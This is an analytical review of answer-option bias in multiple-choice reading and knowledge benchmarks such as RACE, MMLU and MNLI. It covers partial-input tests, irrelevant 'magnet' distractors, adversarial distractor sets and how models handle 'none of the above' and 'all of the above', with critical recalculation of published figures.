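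In reading tests, the obvious shortcut that removing the passage would miss is keyword matching, since it needs both the passage and the options. Choosing wrong answers that fool a partial-input model doesn't solve the problem. SWAG, a test in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a sentence, used wrong answers chosen this way, and BERT still solved it easily when given the full input.

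Partial-input tests also miss any preference that doesn't raise accuracy, such as a preference for "all of the above" in a dataset where that option is correct no more often than chance. Lin and colleagues' magnet options, which are irrelevant options that a model still often selects, can reveal such preferences.

A high score without the passage does not show what a model does when it has the passage, because a model that can answer from the options may still use the passage.

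### Current models without the passage

Models can still answer many RACE questions without the passage. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 380 RACE questions with and without the passage, asking for an answer without step-by-step reasoning. The models scored between 87% and 96% with the passage and between 47% and 67% without it. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest in both conditions. The study removed the passage only at test time and didn't correct for a preference for particular letters, so models may be able to score higher without the passage.

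The same study screened RACE for questions that at least two of three models could answer without the passage, and flagged 64.4%. Independent guessing would flag 15.6%, but that baseline is a little low because all three models come from Google and probably share some knowledge and preferences. The 64.4% is surprisingly high, given that the three models averaged only 51% without the passage on the 380 questions. Even so, the same screen flagged 49.7% of questions on QuALITY, a test with much longer texts.

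Other tests are harder to answer without the passage. On *LongBench v2* (2024), which uses long documents and four options, most models scored between 25% and 30% without the document. This shows that a no-passage score of 50% is avoidable, although, as with the code words, it doesn't prove that the test is free of shortcuts. On *MGAL* (2026), another long-document test, average accuracy fell from 73% to 31% without the document. The questions models could still answer were often about well-known facts, such as the 2030 target date for malaria goals.

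Without answer options, models do much worse. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four models from the open OLMo family answered only 2% to 6% of SQuAD questions without the passage. SQuAD's questions differ from those in RACE, so the gap between scores on the two datasets doesn't measure the effect of the options. On SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions with no answer in the passage, the same models scored between 52% and 56%. The prompt allowed them to reply "unanswerable", and a model that often gives that reply can score well without the passage.

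### Separating shortcuts from memory

Current models may also pick the right answer without the passage or question because they have memorised items from RACE, which has been public since 2017. Eltahir and colleagues' results can't distinguish between memorisation, option cues and knowledge.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created new sentence pairs to address the same problem. They took the first sentences from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two language models that were not being tested write the second sentences. For one set, the models followed MNLI's instructions and examples, which tend to reproduce its cues, such as the word "not" in contradictions. For the other, the researchers instructed the models to avoid the best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels, which left 168 pairs in MNLI's style and 148 written to avoid its cues, plus 52 pairs made from edits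 to Wikipedia articles.

The researchers then deleted words and measured how much of its above-chance performance each model kept:

R = 100 × (score after deletion − chance) / (score before deletion − chance)

For example, a model that falls from 90% to 70% when chance is 33.3% keeps about 65% of its above-chance accuracy. None of the eight models could have memorised the new pairs. If models do well on damaged MNLI items because they remember them, that advantage should disappear on new pairs in the same style. If they rely on cues, they should keep more of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs, as long as the cues survive the deletion.

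| Words deleted | Share kept, MNLI style | Share kept, without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Every model kept more of its score on the MNLI-style pairs when the nouns were gone. The second deletion removes "not" and similar words, and it reversed the result in all seven models tested. A general difference in difficulty between the two sets would not explain the reversal, so this is strong evidence for cues. However, most pairs had only one volunteer to check them, and the sets differ in other ways, such as the length of the second sentence. The result also doesn't rule out that some models have memorised MNLI itself, although models did no better on average on MNLI and similar items whose text appears in a public training collection than on those whose text does not.

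They also tested BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions that come with evidence. Without the evidence, five models kept between 64% and 89% of their above-chance performance. A simple classifier that used only the words of the question did no better on recent test questions than always giving the more common answer (64.5% against 64.9%), so the wording contained no obvious cues and the models most likely relied on biological knowledge. Comparing a large model with such a classifier takes little compute and can distinguish knowledge from crude wording cues, although the classifier can miss subtler ones.

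These experiments used sentence pairs and yes/no questions, so they don't directly measure answer-option bias in reading tests. Measuring it directly would require new passages and questions, with two sets of options for each question: one in the usual exam style and one without the suspected cues.

### Keeping the options but changing the question

Researchers can also replace the question with a wrong one, which keeps the input complete. Mantha (2026) did this in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, using MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions without passages. His models turn the question and each option into vectors and choose the option whose vector is closest to the question's.

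Medical exams reuse answers, such as the names of drugs and organs. In Mantha's training set, 64.5% of questions share their correct answer with at least one other question, so he included a question-blind baseline that always picks the option most often correct in training. It scored 28.1%, compared with 25.0% for chance. His best model scored 46.0%, so frequent answers can account for only a small part of its improvement over chance.

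To check whether the models used the question, Mantha paired each question with another question's options. A model that ignored the question and chose options because they were often correct should still score above chance. In 44 runs, accuracy fell to between 22.7% and 26.7%. The model still receives both a question and options, so a low score is less likely to reflect confusion about a missing part than it would if the question were removed. A reading test could use the same control by pairing each set of options with an unrelated passage and question.

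Before training, Mantha removed every question with an option such as "all of the above" or "both A and B", because his models encode each option separately. Neither control can therefore show how models treat combined options in this dataset.

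## Inserting an irrelevant option to expose a model's preferences

Unlike a partial-input test, Lin and colleagues' method keeps the passage and question intact and adds an option unrelated to either. A model that relies on the passage should not answer a question about quantum computing with a sentence about a film. If a model picks the same irrelevant sentence for many questions, the sentence's wording is probably the reason.

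### Scoring thousands of irrelevant options

Lin and colleagues took their irrelevant options from RACE. They drew 300 passages at random from the test set (1,064 questions) and another 300 from the training set (1,029 questions). They then pooled the four options from every question, for a total of 8,372. They added an option to a question only if it came from a different passage and was not identical to any of the question's own options.

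They then scored all 8,372 options in the pool on the same 346 questions, which accompany 100 passages from the test set. This took about 2.9 million scores for each model. Using all 4,934 questions in the test set would have taken about 41 million.

The interference score of an irrelevant option k is the share of questions on which it outscores all four original options:

T(k) = (1/N) × Σ T(i, k)

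Here N is the number of questions. T(i, k) is 1 if the model scores option k above every original option of question i, and 0 otherwise. For an ideal model, every irrelevant option has an interference score of 0. For a model that makes mistakes but has no preference for particular wording, the interference scores are above 0 but roughly equal. Much higher interference scores for some options than for others therefore indicate a bias.

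Some options would have higher interference scores than others by chance alone. In a random sample of 1,000 options, the average score was between 0.06 and 0.07 for the three smaller models (the "base" versions of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa). If every option had a true score of 0.07, the standard error over 346 questions would be √(0.07 × 0.93 / 346), or about 0.014, and the highest of 8,372 measured scores would be roughly 0.12.

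The highest interference scores were around 0.8, all for combined options such as "all the above". This means the models chose these phrases over all four original options in about 80% of questions. Ordinary sentences could also score far above chance. For example, "The passage doesn't tell us the end of the story of the movie" had an average score of about 0.34.

To choose their magnet options, Lin and colleagues averaged each option's interference score over the large versions of the three models and took 20 from the top of the ranking. They allowed only three combined options, which would otherwise have crowded out the rest. When they retested the 20 on the whole RACE test set, the scores were very similar. This was a useful check because the top of a long ranking always includes some options that scored high by chance, and only 7% of the retest questions had been used in the first round.

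Different models favoured the same options. The correlation between two models' interference scores averaged about 0.76 and tended to be higher for two versions of the same model. Someone trying to mislead one model could therefore find magnets by testing another. But Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all six models on RACE, so the correlation is no evidence that the same magnets would attract a model trained on other questions.

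### From an interference score to an attack

For the interference score, an irrelevant option counts only if the model prefers it to all four original options. In their attack, Lin and colleagues kept to the four options of a real test question by replacing one distractor with a magnet, and left the passage, the question and the correct option unchanged. The attack therefore succeeds if the model prefers the magnet to just the three remaining options.

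The difference is easiest to see in an example. The question and options below come from the paper, and the scores are invented.

| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| A. can reduce the cost of computers | 0.5 |
| B. can make computers run by themselves | 2.6 |
| C. will work by using transistors (correct) | 2.0 |
| D. has been put in use so far | −0.3 |
| Irrelevant: misfortune may be an actual blessing | 2.3 |

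The model picks B over the irrelevant option, so this question adds nothing to that option's interference score. If the attack replaces B, however, the model picks the irrelevant option over A, C and D. If the attack replaces D, the model still picks B.

The two measures can disagree only on questions the model was already getting wrong, as it was here. When the correct option has the highest score, a magnet that beats it has beaten all four. The attack can also help the model. If the irrelevant option had scored −1.0, replacing B would have left C with the highest score and turned a wrong answer into a right one. So:

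attacked accuracy = original accuracy − correct answers lost to the magnet + correct answers gained by removing a distractor

Lin and colleagues report the attacked accuracy for two magnets on the whole test set:

| Model | Original | With "A, B and C" | With the movie sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 61.4% | 9.4% | 38.1% |
| BERT-large | 68.1% | 16.7% | 52.4% |
| ALBERT-base | 68.3% | 21.7% | 33.4% |
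| ALBERT-large | 75.2% | 6.4% | 50.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 73.8% | 16.6% | 65.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.6% | 29.7% | 79.8% |

With "A, B and C" as the inserted option, five of the six models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, although the paper describes performance under attack as chance-level. ALBERT-large got only 6.4% right. A model can do that badly only if it consistently prefers a wrong option.

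The table also sets limits on each model's interference score. The score is at least the fall in accuracy, since the attack can turn a correct answer into a wrong one only through interference, and at most the share of wrong answers after the attack, since every case of interference produces a wrong answer. For RoBERTa-large, this puts the score between 0.55 and 0.70 for "A, B and C" but only between 0.05 and 0.20 for the movie sentence. The average across models for the movie sentence is 0.34, so their scores differ widely.

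In each of the three families, the large model lost fewer points to the movie sentence than the base model did. Larger models did not consistently do better with "A, B and C", which lowered every model's score by between 47 and 69 points and ALBERT-large's the most. Scoring the options one at a time would explain this difference. A better model can tell that a sentence about a film doesn't answer the question, but it still can't check "A, B and C" against options that are missing from its input.

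### Whether the magnets are really irrelevant

A combined option could answer almost any question, so it is not irrelevant in the ordinary sense. In the attack it is always wrong, because at least one of the other options is wrong, but these models cannot check that. The attack may even replace option A with "A, B and C", which then refers to itself. A person would notice this, but the model has no information about an option's position in the list.

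As in the toy calculation, a high score for such an option may simply have minimised the training loss on RACE. If so, an interference score of 0.8 is evidence of an answer-option bias but poor evidence that the model ignores the passage, because the model may have used the passage well and still had no way to reject the option.

The ordinary sentences are better evidence because the passage and question are enough to rule them out, but they are still imperfect. A passage about quantum computers doesn't tell us how the story of a movie ends, so the movie sentence is true of that passage, even though it doesn't answer the question. Some other magnets would be good answers to certain questions. "Introduce the topic of the passage" could be the purpose of an opening paragraph, and "one good turn deserves another" could be the moral of a story. Lin and colleagues' rule ensured that an option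 came from a different passage, but not that it was unsuitable.

Accidental matches like these probably explain some of the low interference scores, since most options in the pool scored above zero. They are much less likely to explain why a model would prefer a sentence about a film to every original option in a third of questions.

Lin and colleagues did not investigate which features make an ordinary sentence attractive. Eight of the 17 ordinary magnets contain "not" or a contraction of it, such as "didn't give the real answer" and "not strictly stuck to". Negative statements are often true of a passage for trivial reasons, so a preference for them would resemble the preference for cautious wording. But eight may not be unusually many, because it is not known how common negation is among all 8,372 options. Counting would settle that, and scoring positive and negative versions of the same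 sentence would then test whether models prefer negative statements.

### The test with people

Lin and colleagues also checked whether the magnets confuse people. Twenty people answered 20 questions online, ten unmodified and ten with a magnet. Four of the ten magnets were combined options such as "Both B and C". Accuracy was 90% on the unmodified questions and 94% on those with a magnet.

Twenty people answering ten questions gives 200 answers for each condition. Even if people chose the magnet every time they made a mistake on the attacked questions, they chose it at most 6% of the time. This is enough to show that people are far less vulnerable than the models, at least to these magnets.

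The small rise in accuracy means little. The attacked and unmodified questions were separate sets of ten, so one or two easy questions could account for it. Removing a distractor may also have helped people, as it can help a model.

The comparison is also unfair to the models for combined options such as "Both B and C". People saw all four options together, so they could check B and C, whereas the models saw each option alone. If people were shown only the passage, the question and one option, and asked how likely that option was to be correct, they might well rate "all of the above" highly too. The comparison is fairer for ordinary sentences, which a reader can reject without seeing the other options.

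### How much comes from fine-tuning

Because the models' preferences before and after fine-tuning were uncorrelated, Lin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overrides the biases from pretraining and introduces new ones. The models already had preferences before fine-tuning. At that stage, RoBERTa-base answered 22.5% of questions correctly, slightly below chance, and the average irrelevant option beat all four original options on 36% of questions. Random scoring of the five options would have given 20%. Fine-tuning reduced the 36% figure to 6%. For BERT-base, the equivalent figure was 5% before fine-tuning and 7% after.

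The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The final scoring weights W have no useful values until fine-tuning, and Lin and colleagues don't say what values they used before that. Researchers usually start with random values, in which case the untrained model's preferences would depend partly on chance, and different random weights would favour different options.

The models in which the researchers trained only W are a better comparison. Their preferences correlated weakly with those of the fully trained models, so some preferences may come from the original encoder. These partly trained models were only 29% to 39% accurate, so they may understate how much of the encoder's influence remains in a good model.

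BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa were pretrained differently but fine-tuned on the same RACE questions, and they came to favour similar options. This is further evidence that the preferences come mainly from fine-tuning. However, the models were also pretrained on overlapping kinds of text, which could explain the similarity too. To separate the two explanations, researchers could fine-tune the same model on different exam datasets and compare the magnets.

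### Training with a fifth option

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues showed the models irrelevant options during fine-tuning. They took the 400 options with the highest interference scores and added one of them, chosen at random, to every question in the RACE training set. Each training question then had five options, and the added one was always wrong, so training pushed its score down. The test questions still had four options.

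The researchers tried this on the base version of each model:

| Model after the new training | Unmodified test | With "A, B and C" | With the movie sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 60.1% | 57.6% | 67.0% |
| ALBERT-base | 68.9% | 68.1% | 74.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 72.3% | 72.5% | 77.8% |

Accuracy on the unmodified test stayed within about 1.5 points of its level under ordinary training. Accuracy with "A, B and C" rose from 9.4% to 57.6% for BERT-base and from 16.6% to 72.5% for RoBERTa-base.

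All three models did better with the movie sentence than on the unmodified test, because the attack removes a distractor that a teacher wrote to be tempting. Once a model has learned to reject the movie sentence, it has only two tempting distractors left.

The size of the gain fits this explanation. BERT-base got 39.9% of the unmodified questions wrong. If the attack replaces a distractor at random, it removes the model's wrong choice in a third of those cases, or 13.3% of all questions. Accuracy rose by 6.9 points, so the model must have picked the correct option in about half of those questions. The same calculation gives about half for ALBERT-base and 60% for RoBERTa-base. These rates are plausible for models choosing among three options, although the calculation assumes that they never pick the movie sentence.

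Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, had a similar concern when they turned open questions into multiple-choice ones. For a question about which European country first abolished capital punishment, the answer was Norway, and the distractors, taken at random from other questions, were "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6". A model could pick Norway because it was the only country listed, so they also used a language model to write plausible distractors, such as Germany and Italy.

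The "A, B and C" attack produced no comparable gain, even though it also removes a distractor. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower than with the movie sentence, most likely because the models still sometimes chose "A, B and C". If so, the new training reduced their preference for combined options but did not eliminate it.

The effect of training carried over to new options. Lin and colleagues tested the 1,000 options with the highest interference scores, and the scores fell both for the 400 used in training and for the other 600. Training with high-scoring options also lowered the scores of 1,186 randomly chosen options more than training with low-scoring options did.

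This training could make the model less accurate on questions where a combined option is correct. It adds combined options to many questions where they are wrong. If 20 of the 400 added options were combined options, for example, one would appear as a wrong answer in 5% of all training questions. The model would then learn to give such options low scores, even in the original RACE questions where they are correct. Lin and colleagues don't report accuracy on those questions separately. If they are rare, a model could get most of them wrong with hardly any effect on its total score.

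### Plausible distractors in AdvRACE

*Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdvRACE, a set of four altered versions of the RACE test set. Its changes are tailored to each question, whereas a magnet is a single phrase that researchers insert into every question. Two versions change the text, either by inserting misleading sentences into the passage or by swapping letters within words. The other two replace all three distractors with plausible new ones.

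To make the extracted distractors, Si, Yang and colleagues used a model that finds answers within a text. They kept three of its top 20 suggestions from the passage that shared few words with one another or with the correct option. To make the generated distractors, they used a language model trained on exam distractors to write 50 candidates from the passage and question, and again kept three different ones.

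| Model | Original | Extracted distractors | Generated distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 68.5% | 32.9% | 56.3% |
| XLNet | 79.9% | 44.0% | 64.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 83.7% | 48.8% | 68.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 86.0% | 52.0% | 70.9% |

The extracted distractors reduced the models' performance more, and Si, Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the models rely heavily on matching text. That would be keyword matching rather than an answer-option bias. Extracted distractors are also harder to reject than a random sentence for anyone who misreads the passage. A wrong answer on AdvRACE may therefore come from keyword matching, misreading or a preference for certain wording. Lin and colleagues' method isolates that preference better because it puts the same words into every question.

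A single magnet can also lower a model's score more than several extracted distractors. RoBERTa-large scored 29.7% with one "A, B and C" option and 48.8% with three extracted distractors. The movie sentence, however, affected the model less than either kind of AdvRACE distractor.

Plausible distractors may themselves be correct. Si, Yang and colleagues asked professional annotators to answer 50 questions from each version and let them mark questions as unanswerable. The annotators judged 98% of the questions in both distractor versions answerable and got about 95% right. Even so, one example in the paper is doubtful. A boy comes home in tears, and the correct option is that he failed his Chinese exam. The model instead chose the extracted distractor "'zeroes' on his Chinese spelling test", which means essentially the same thing, so its answer counts as wrong even though its reading was fine.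 An unrelated sentence is much less likely to accidentally be correct.

In *Counterfactual Variable Control for Robust and Interpretable Question Answering*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2020) replaced a distractor with the correct answer to another question about the same passage. The passage supports this option, so a model has to use the question to reject it. On RACE, the accuracy of BERT-base fell from 64.7% to 56.0% with one such option and to 50.1% with two.

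In Lin and colleagues' attack, the movie sentence lowered BERT-base's score by 23 points, more than either of these changes. A sentence from an unrelated passage therefore did more harm than a true statement about the right passage. However, the comparison is between two separately trained models. It also favours a larger drop from the movie sentence, because Lin and colleagues selected that sentence for its high interference score, while Yu and colleagues used whatever answers the passage's other questions supplied.

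### What a model learns when it trains against an attack

The AdvRACE results are also a reason for caution about Lin and colleagues' remedy. Si, Yang and colleagues applied the extraction method to a quarter of the training questions, added the altered copies to the training data and retrained RoBERTa-large. Its accuracy with extracted distractors rose from 48.8% to 89.4%, which was higher than its accuracy on the original test, where it fell from 83.7% to 80.0%.

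They then trained and tested the model on the options alone. It scored 39.8% on the original data, 73.8% with extracted distractors and 83.7% with generated ones. The new distractors had a recognisable style, so a model could reject them without reading the passage or question. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from this new shortcut.

A model might reject the fifth option, the movie sentence, because it doesn't fit the passage or because the model has learned to score that kind of sentence low everywhere. Either would raise attacked accuracy. Lin and colleagues' test on 600 unused options rules out simple memorisation of the 400, but those 600 came next in the same ranking and may share the same wording. An options-only test on the five-option training questions would show how easily a model can recognise the added option.

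Si, Yang and colleagues ran a more direct check on another of their attacks, which inserts misleading sentences that each combine an altered version of the question with a distractor. After training against the attack, RoBERTa-large handled it well (88.0%). The researchers then inserted a sentence that combined the real question with the correct answer, which should have made the task very easy. The original model got 95.8% of the questions right, but the retrained model got only 19.7%. It seems to have learned to avoid any option repeated in an inserted sentence.

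An equivalent check of the fifth-option training would use genuine questions where "all of the above" or "A, B and C" is correct. If the retrained model does much worse on these questions than the original model, it has learned to avoid combined options instead of judging them. Some loss would be hard to avoid if the model scores each option separately.

### Related tests on other models and datasets

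Before Lin and colleagues, *Frustratingly Poor Performance of Reading Comprehension Models on Non-adversarial Examples* (Parikh, Sai and colleagues, 2019) had also borrowed options from other questions. It replaced all three distractors in RACE questions with random borrowed options to make the questions easier. The questions did become easier for people, who got 86.4% of 500 right without seeing the passage.

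The models Parikh and colleagues tested were older than BERT and scored between 42% and 44% on the original questions. Borrowed distractors didn't help them. The best model went from 44.1% to 43.6%, and three others also stayed within a point of their original scores. Since removing three tempting distractors should help a competent reader a lot, the irrelevant options must have been about as attractive to these models as the real distractors. But such weak models may have been bad at recognising relevance. Parikh and colleagues did not check whether the models chose particular options repeatedly, which is what an interference score measures.

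The closest independent parallel is *Combating Short Circuit Behavior in Natural Language Reasoning*, by Huang, Ren and Zhu. They took questions a model had answered correctly and replaced a wrong choice with the correct answer to another, randomly chosen question. They used four datasets: ROC (choosing a story's ending), COPA (causes and effects), ARCT (arguments) and ReClor, the logical reasoning test that Liusie and colleagues also used. The first three have two choices per question and ReClor has four.

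Using correct answers as the replacements means that any wording typical of correct answers appears in both choices, so a model that relied only on such wording would get about half of the two-choice questions right. The table gives the share of questions that each model still answered correctly, first after ordinary training and then after training that included similar swaps.

| Dataset | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
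|---|---|---|---|
| ROC | 90.8% → 98.5% | 83.3% → 98.8% | 88.8% → 99.3% |
| COPA | 68.7% → 97.3% | 60.3% → 94.7% | 78.0% → 98.2% |
| ARCT | 78.5% → 96.1% | 59.1% → 92.5% | 60.3% → 92.8% |
| ReClor | 50.9% → 96.2% | 62.9% → 98.9% | 70.2% → 96.8% |

The models had answered all of these questions correctly before the swap, but afterwards XLNet got only 59.1% right on ARCT, not far above guessing. Training with swaps largely solved the problem and changed each model's accuracy on the unmodified ReClor test by less than two points, much as Lin and colleagues found for RACE.

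These results extend two of Lin and colleagues' findings beyond RACE: models often choose irrelevant options over correct ones, and training with such options reduces the problem. They do not extend the finding about magnets, because Huang and colleagues used random replacements and did not look for options that attract a model across many questions. They also did not test combined options. A search found no study that repeats the whole procedure, from a large pool of options to interference scores, on another dataset or on large language models.

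Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of an extra option to large language models in a different form. They add an auxiliary answer choice to reduce selection bias, a model's systematic preference for certain answer choices. Their method also works in black-box settings, where the user can't change the model.

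## "All of the above" and "none of the above" in large language models

Lin and colleagues' models could not check an option such as "A, B and C" because they never saw the options it referred to. A large language model usually gets the whole list in its prompt, so it has the text it needs to reject a combined option. This removes one cause of the preference for combined options, but the model can still misjudge the options it sees. Most of the evidence on large language models concerns "none of the above", which is easier to test.

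### What each option asserts

"All of the above" is true only if every other option is true, and "none of the above" only if every other option is false. When there are three other options, each therefore combines three claims, and misjudging any one of them can lead to a wrong answer.

A model that accepts options too readily will choose "all of the above" too often and "none of the above" too rarely. As an invented example, suppose it accepts a true option 95% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, and judges each option independently. When all three options are true, it accepts all of them with probability 0.95³, or 86%, and correctly picks "all of the above". When all three are false, it rejects all of them with probability 0.8³, or 51%, so it misses a correct "none of the above" about half the time.

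If the model accepts false options 40% of the time instead, it correctly chooses "none of the above" in only 22% of the questions where that is the answer (0.6³). It also wrongly chooses "all of the above" in 15% of the questions where just one option is true (0.95 × 0.4²), up from 4%. A model that avoids "none of the above" may therefore still favour "all of the above".

A model can answer an ordinary four-option question by comparing the options and choosing the best one. When "none of the above" is an option, the model must also decide whether the best of the other options is good enough.

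A researcher can make "none of the above" correct by replacing the correct option with it. This doesn't work for "all of the above", because the remaining options are still false. To test models on questions where "all of the above" is correct, researchers have to write new questions or find existing ones.

### Removing the correct answer from a knowledge test

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 language models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. MMLU mainly tests knowledge, and most of its questions have no reading passage. Only 352 of its questions already include "none of the above".

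Some questions become unsuitable when "none of the above" replaces the correct answer. In one, the correct term for an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind is "a fetus". Without that option, "an embryo", the stage before, becomes a tempting choice. Tam and colleagues therefore kept questions with one exact answer and no natural sequence among the options. GPT-4o did most of the sorting, and people agreed with its labels on 72.4% of a 200-question sample. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for this check, but kappa corrects for chance agreement and can't exceed the raw agreement, so one of the figures must be wrong. Some unsuitable questions probably remain.

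The models reasoned step by step before choosing. The table gives the average accuracy of all 28 and the results for three of them:

| Condition | Average | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original options | 73.8% | 90.8% | 93.1% | 80.2% |
| "None of the above" replaces a distractor | 67.4% | 85.2% | 85.5% | 76.0% |
| "None of the above" replaces the correct option | 35.0% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 20.6% |

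Claude 3 Haiku scored below the 25% expected from guessing when "none of the above" was correct. Lack of knowledge can't explain results like this. If a model guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know, an accuracy of 73.8% means it knows the answer to about 65% of the questions. But when "none of the above" was correct, the models chose it only 35% of the time on average.

All 28 models lost accuracy in the second condition, which suggests that they sometimes chose "none of the above" when it was wrong. A model that never chose that option would gain accuracy, because it would have one fewer tempting distractor.

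The fall was smallest where a model can work out the answer without using the options. It was 18% in college mathematics and 20% in high-school mathematics, against 66% in business ethics (48% in the paper's abstract). Tam and colleagues suggest that a calculated answer makes it easy to tell that no option matches, whereas an ethics question requires the model to weigh the options against each other. But the swap may also damage ethics questions more, because the second-best answer may be defensible once the best is gone, so choosing it isn't clearly a mistake.

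The newest of the 28 models date from early 2025, so the percentages describe systems well behind those of late 2026.

### Why a correlation of 0.990 doesn't rule out a bias

In an appendix, Tam and colleagues added "all of the above" as a fifth option that was never correct. They found a correlation of 0.990 between the models' accuracy with and without this option, and concluded that the models are generally robust to it.

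A correlation measures whether the models that did well before still do well relative to the others, so it doesn't change if every score falls by the same amount or halves. Suppose three models score 90%, 70% and 50%, and an attractive fifth option lowers their scores to 70%, 50% and 30%. The correlation is 1, although every model now chooses a wrong option much more often.

In the paper's main experiment, every model lost accuracy when "none of the above" was a distractor, yet the correlation between results on these questions and the originals was 0.98. When "none of the above" was the correct answer, average accuracy fell by more than half, and the correlation was still 0.869.

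Tam and colleagues don't report how often each model chose "all of the above", which would show whether the models favour that option. Accuracy on the five-option version would be less direct evidence, because adding an option also lowers chance accuracy from 25% to 20%.

The questions were also an easy test, because they came from the set selected for having one exact answer and mutually exclusive options. Four different men can't all have been the first president of the United States, for example, so a model that sees their names listed can reject "all of the above" without knowing any history. A harder test would use questions where two options are true and the third is subtly false.

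### Training a model to choose "none of the above"

Tam and colleagues also tried to teach Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to use "none of the above". They wrote versions of MMLU training questions in which the option was either the correct answer or a distractor, and had the model generate eight answers to each version. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on correct answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones. The comparison model had similar training on questions without the option.

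| Training | MMLU, original | MMLU, "none" correct | MMLU, "none" wrong | GPQA, "none" correct | GPQA, "none" wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the option | 63.2% | 28.5% | 64.1% | 18.2% | 39.0% |
| Supervised | 62.5% | 49.5% | 55.0% | 24.2% | 34.9% |
| DPO | 63.6% | 57.7% | 54.7% | 38.9% | 30.0% |

GPQA is a harder set of science questions that the training didn't use. (The paper's text gives 52.3% for supervised training when "none" is correct. According to its own table that is the average over both conditions, and the right figure is 49.5%.)

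Both methods helped when "none of the above" was correct and did harm when it was wrong. How much a model gains overall depends on how often the option is correct. DPO added 29.2 points in one case and cost 9.4 in the other, so it breaks even when

29.2 × q = 9.4 × (1 − q)

where q is the share of questions on which "none of the above" is correct. That gives q = 9.4 / 38.6, or about 24%. If the option is correct a quarter of the time, as it would be if every option were equally likely to be right, the DPO model scores 55.5% and the comparison model 55.2%. The supervised model does worse than both, at 53.6%. The averages in the paper look better because they give the two conditions equal weight.

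Most of the change therefore looks like an increase in how often the option is chosen, with less improvement in identifying when it is correct. Tam and colleagues inspected the comparison model's replies and found that it avoided "none of the above". With the option as a distractor, the model was in effect choosing among three options, which also explains why it scored slightly higher (64.1%) than on the original questions (63.2%).

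### High selection rates with the question hidden

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) found the opposite preference in one experiment in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*. They compared 27 models, including some reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. "None of the above" replaced the correct option in a quarter of the four-option questions and a random distractor in the rest, so it was the right answer 25% of the time. Reasoning models chose it 55.82% of the time and the other models 30.05%.

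But these rates come from runs in which the models saw the options without the question, so they could not judge whether any option was correct. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models often treated the task as a trick question, to which "none" would be a common answer. The rates show answer-option bias in isolation, but they are little evidence of how the models answer when they can read the question.

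For that, a study needs two rates: h, the share of questions on which a model chooses "none" when it is correct, and f, the share on which it chooses "none" when it is wrong. The overall selection rate is then

qh + (1 − q)f

A model that isn't given the question must have almost the same h and f, whatever its preference, while one that is given the question should have a high h and a low f.

Raman and colleagues give figures of this kind from another comparison, in which the models seem to have worked on the question before they saw the options. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, chose "none" 58% of the time when it was correct and 6% of the time when it was wrong. If "none" were correct in a quarter of the questions, the model would choose it 19% of the time (0.25 × 58% + 0.75 × 6%). So a reasoning model can choose "none" too rarely when it has the question,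 even though such models choose "none" far too often without the question.

The models chose "none" in 12% to 60% of the questions where it was the correct answer. These figures need some caution because they imply that "none" was correct in nearly 40% of the scored questions for DeepSeek R1 and about 99% for one version of Microsoft's Phi-4, although the design sets the share at 25%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

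### Famous names and plausible distractors

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, found much stronger avoidance. They tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on questions whose answers are mostly names, such as Marie de' Medici. They measured the popularity of each name by the views of its Wikipedia page. In one condition, "none of the above" was correct and the other options were one famous name and two obscure ones. The models chose "none of the above" 11% of the time and the famous name 34%. (A table that averages all the models and datasets puts the first figure at 14.5%.)

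Abdallah and colleagues attribute the failure to a preference for popular names, but their figures suggest that most of it in this condition comes from a preference for any name over "none of the above", and that popularity plays a small part. If 11% of choices go to "none" and 34% to the famous name, the two obscure names share 55%, or about 27% each. A model that avoided "none" equally often and chose among the names at random would pick each about 30% of the time, around four points less than the famous name's share.

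The models also had low accuracy when the correct name was on the list, averaging 42.5% with randomly chosen distractors. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell that it is missing, so part of the models' avoidance of "none of the above" may reflect a lack of knowledge.

Unlike the other models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite did better when "none of the above" was correct. On one dataset it chose the option in 68.6% of such questions, but scored only 31.2% when a name was correct. It may simply be biased towards the option, but this study can't confirm that because it never used "none of the above" as a distractor, so f is unknown for every model.

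The paper's correction, which lowers the probability of popular options, raised accuracy in this condition from 14.5% to 25.9%. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because Abdallah and colleagues give "none of the above" a popularity of zero, so the correction favours it by design. They didn't test frontier models in this condition.

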